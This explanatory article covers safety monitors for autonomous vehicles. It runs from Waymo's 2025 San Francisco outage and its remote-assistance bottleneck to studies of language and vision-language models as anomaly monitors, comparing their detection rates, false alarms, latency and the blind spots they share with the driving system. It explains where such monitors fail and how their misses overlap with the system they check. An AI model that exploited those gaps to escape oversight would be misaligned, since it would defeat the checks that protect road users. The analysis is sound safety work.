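On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out its traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions across the city with their hazard lights flashing. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo paused its service at about 6 pm.

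Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. During a larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but requests for confirmation spiked, the staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

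Staffing for the average number of questions works only if the cars need help at different times, and a power cut can make them all need it at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two people can handle the resulting 100 questions an hour. If a power cut makes every car send two questions an hour, the total rises to 2,000 and the company needs 34 people.

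Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. The same staff shortage affected the people trying to clear the roads. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and that emergency workers once spent 53 minutes on hold. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, notes that some stalled cars were blocking other driverless taxis, so someone would have had to work out which to move first.

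Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports him, since the cars successfully crossed thousands of junctions where the traffic lights were out. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

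Waymo responded with a software update that tells its cars about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the cars ask remote workers for help less often, the queue of requests will be shorter, but the workers will have fewer chances to catch a mistake. How much that matters depends on how good the workers' answers are. Three weeks later in Austin, a Waymo drove past a school bus because a remote worker gave it the wrong answer.

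GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that San Francisco now uses digital boundaries to keep driverless taxis away from large events.

### Traffic lights on a truck

Stopping and asking works only if the system detects that something is wrong, and in many common-sense failures it doesn't. One Tesla was following a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, and its screen showed a stream of traffic lights flowing towards the car. Other Teslas braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The software had recognised the objects correctly but failed to detect that they weren't controlling traffic.

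Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model could catch such cases. The researchers recreated these cases in a driving simulator, along with oddities such as an elephant in the next lane. Twice a second, a vision program listed the objects and places in the camera picture, such as "a traffic light on a truck". OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 then answered questions about each object, including whether it was common on the road and whether it could make the car do something unsafe.

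The model caught 92% of the 50 strange scenes but also flagged 22% of the ordinary views, or about one false alarm every two seconds. It did worst on ordinary traffic lights, flagging 46% of those views. Many mistakes came from the vision program, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the model caught every strange scene and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

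The language model made some of the errors itself. In one scene it received a correct description of a stop sign on a billboard and classified it as normal on the grounds that a self-driving car should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. Changing the order of the objects in the list reversed that answer.

### Time to think

A driving monitor also has to be fast. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that a delay in diagnosing a problem may cause the collision the monitor is supposed to prevent. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 took about 19 seconds to reason through a scene. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 260 metres in that time.

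One safeguard combines a fast check with a slow one. The fast check converts each scene into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with stored lists from normal operation. It runs about 20 times a second and detects only that something is unusual. A language model then takes longer to decide whether it is dangerous.

The robot has to stay safe in the meantime, so it continuously plans several escape routes, such as landing in a field or in a car park, that all begin with the same movements. When the fast check raises an alarm, the robot makes those shared movements, usually slowing down, so that every route is still open when the answer arrives.

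In 500 simulated drone flights, the drone always reached the landing place that the language model chose. With a simpler planner, which looked for an escape route only after the danger had been confirmed, it did so in 15% of flights. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, far less than GPT-4 needed in the timing test. The result shows that planning can make up for a known delay, but it doesn't show that the model's decisions are good, because a flight counted as a success even if the model had chosen badly.

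The problem is easier for slower vehicles. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a ship system in which a model that reads images chooses a fallback manoeuvre after an alarm. If the model fails to answer properly, the ship holds its position and alerts a control centre on shore.

### Monitors in 2025 and 2026

Newer monitors look at pictures or video directly, so they don't depend on a list of objects.

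Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, trained a small model on photographs of real roads labelled by a larger model, after people had corrected many of the labels. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, cut the time per check to about half a second. They tested their monitor on video clips made for Britain's driving theory test.

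In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two models whether a car's planned path would lead to a collision. Used directly, the models flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the dangerous paths. The researchers then used thousands of earlier cases with known outcomes to set the alarm threshold so that the monitor would miss about one dangerous path in ten. The monitor came close to that target, but it also flagged about half of the safe paths.

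In November, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*. Their model uses the beginning of a clip to predict what a good driver would do next, then compares that with what the car did. For example, a car that stops for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard has made a mistake, because a good driver would keep going. All the clips were computer-generated.

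| Monitor | Bad or unusual cases caught | Normal cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of objects, 2023 | 92% | 22% |
| Road photographs, 2025 | 91% | About 3% |
| Half-second video check, March 2026 | 77% | 47% |
| Planned path, October 2026 | 88–90% | 44–52% |
| Expected action, November 2026 | 77% | 12% |

(The 3% assumes that half of the test photographs showed something unusual.)

The tests differ too much for the table to rank the monitors. Even the photograph model, which has the best figures, would raise many false alarms on the road. If one scene in 10,000 is unusual, a 3% false-alarm rate means more than 300 false alarms for each correct one. The November monitor had fewer false alarms than most, but a version of it took a median of 47 seconds per clip, so for now it is more useful for reviewing recorded drives than for stopping a car.

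These were mostly small models that can run on a vehicle's own computer or a single powerful processor. The strongest models of December 2026 would probably do better, but using them means sending pictures to a data centre and waiting for a reply. Runwal and colleagues concluded that their monitor should not be the only safety layer.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor is useful only when the main system is wrong, so its average score can be misleading. Suppose a driving system misjudges one scene in 10,000 and its monitor misses 10% of bad scenes overall. If their errors are independent, both fail on one scene in 100,000. But if the monitor misses 90% of the scenes the driving system misjudges, both fail on nine in 100,000, which is only slightly better than the ten in 100,000 with no monitor.

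Elhafsi and colleagues found a blind spot of this kind. They compared their language model with SCOD, a method that estimates the uncertainty in a vision program's output.

| Problem | Caught by the language model | Caught by SCOD |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects in an odd setting | 92% | 30% |
| Mistakes by the vision program | 9% | 80% |

The language model could reason about a traffic light on a truck, but it rarely detected the vision program's misidentifications, because a wrong list of objects can look ordinary. SCOD had the opposite weakness, so the two methods would be more useful together. However, both raised many false alarms when looking for vision mistakes.

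Monitors that work directly from images don't need the list, but they also miss some errors. One version of Adejumo and colleagues' monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Half of its errors came from a single group of scenes involving a mural. When the model correctly worked out what the car should do, it nearly always compared that correctly with what the car did. It mainly failed at understanding the scene, as Waymo's cars often did.

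A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and stop a car for no reason, because language models sometimes apply conditions that aren't there.

Using a different model as the monitor helps less than it seems to if both models learned from similar images or use the same camera. Giving the monitor independent information is more valuable. At Warsaw, the radio altimeter showed that the aircraft was on the ground when the landing gear signal still did not.

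### A snake on the line

In July 2026, an inspection system on a British train reported a possible rail defect that turned out to be a snake crossing the track. Railway PRO's *AI mistook a snake for a rail defect* explains that the operator, London North Eastern Railway, has cameras on several trains. The software looks for possible defects and reports them to Network Rail, which maintains the tracks. The snake caused no disruption.

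Over-reporting is acceptable in a system like this because missing a defect does far more harm than looking at an extra picture. A track defect in Cambridgeshire in January 2026 caused more than 10,000 minutes of delays. A week later, the system flagged a minor fault near Retford, and engineers repaired it overnight without delaying any trains, according to Rail Technology Magazine. LNER presumably chose a flattering example, and neither report gives the number of false alarms staff have to sort through.

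The balance is easy to calculate. If checking a picture costs *C*, missing a defect costs *L*, and the chance that the picture shows a defect is *p*, an alarm is worthwhile when

*p > C / L*

If a check is as bad as five minutes of delay and a missed defect is as bad as 10,000 minutes, the system should report anything with more than a one-in-2,000 chance of being a defect. Even 1,000 false alarms for each real defect would be acceptable.

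False alarms are much harder to justify when they trigger immediate action, such as the school lockdown over a clarinet. The railway's staff can check each alarm properly while the train keeps running. But people who dismiss hundreds of alarms caused by snakes and shadows may eventually dismiss one caused by a cracked rail.

### What each safeguard catches and costs

Safeguards that need fewer resources are fast and reliable but work mostly with numbers. Those that can interpret meaning are slower, raise more false alarms, or need people to be available.

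| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility check | Impossible values and sudden jumps | Wrong values that are possible | Occasional rejection of a true reading |
| Median of three sensors | One faulty sensor | Faults that two sensors share | Extra parts, weight and maintenance |
| Simplex design | Actions that would soon make a collision unavoidable | Actions that are wrong but physically safe, such as entering an empty closed lane | Overcautious behaviour and the work of proving safety |
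| Stopping and asking a person | Situations that the system recognises as confusing | Mistakes that it makes confidently | Staff, delays and blocked roads when many machines ask at once |
| Language model as monitor | Familiar things in the wrong setting | Some real hazards, and errors in the information it receives | False alarms, and from half a second to most of a minute per check |
| Over-reporting to human reviewers | Anything that looks like a defect | Defects that look normal, and real alarms that tired reviewers dismiss | Staff time, and it only works where the answer can wait |
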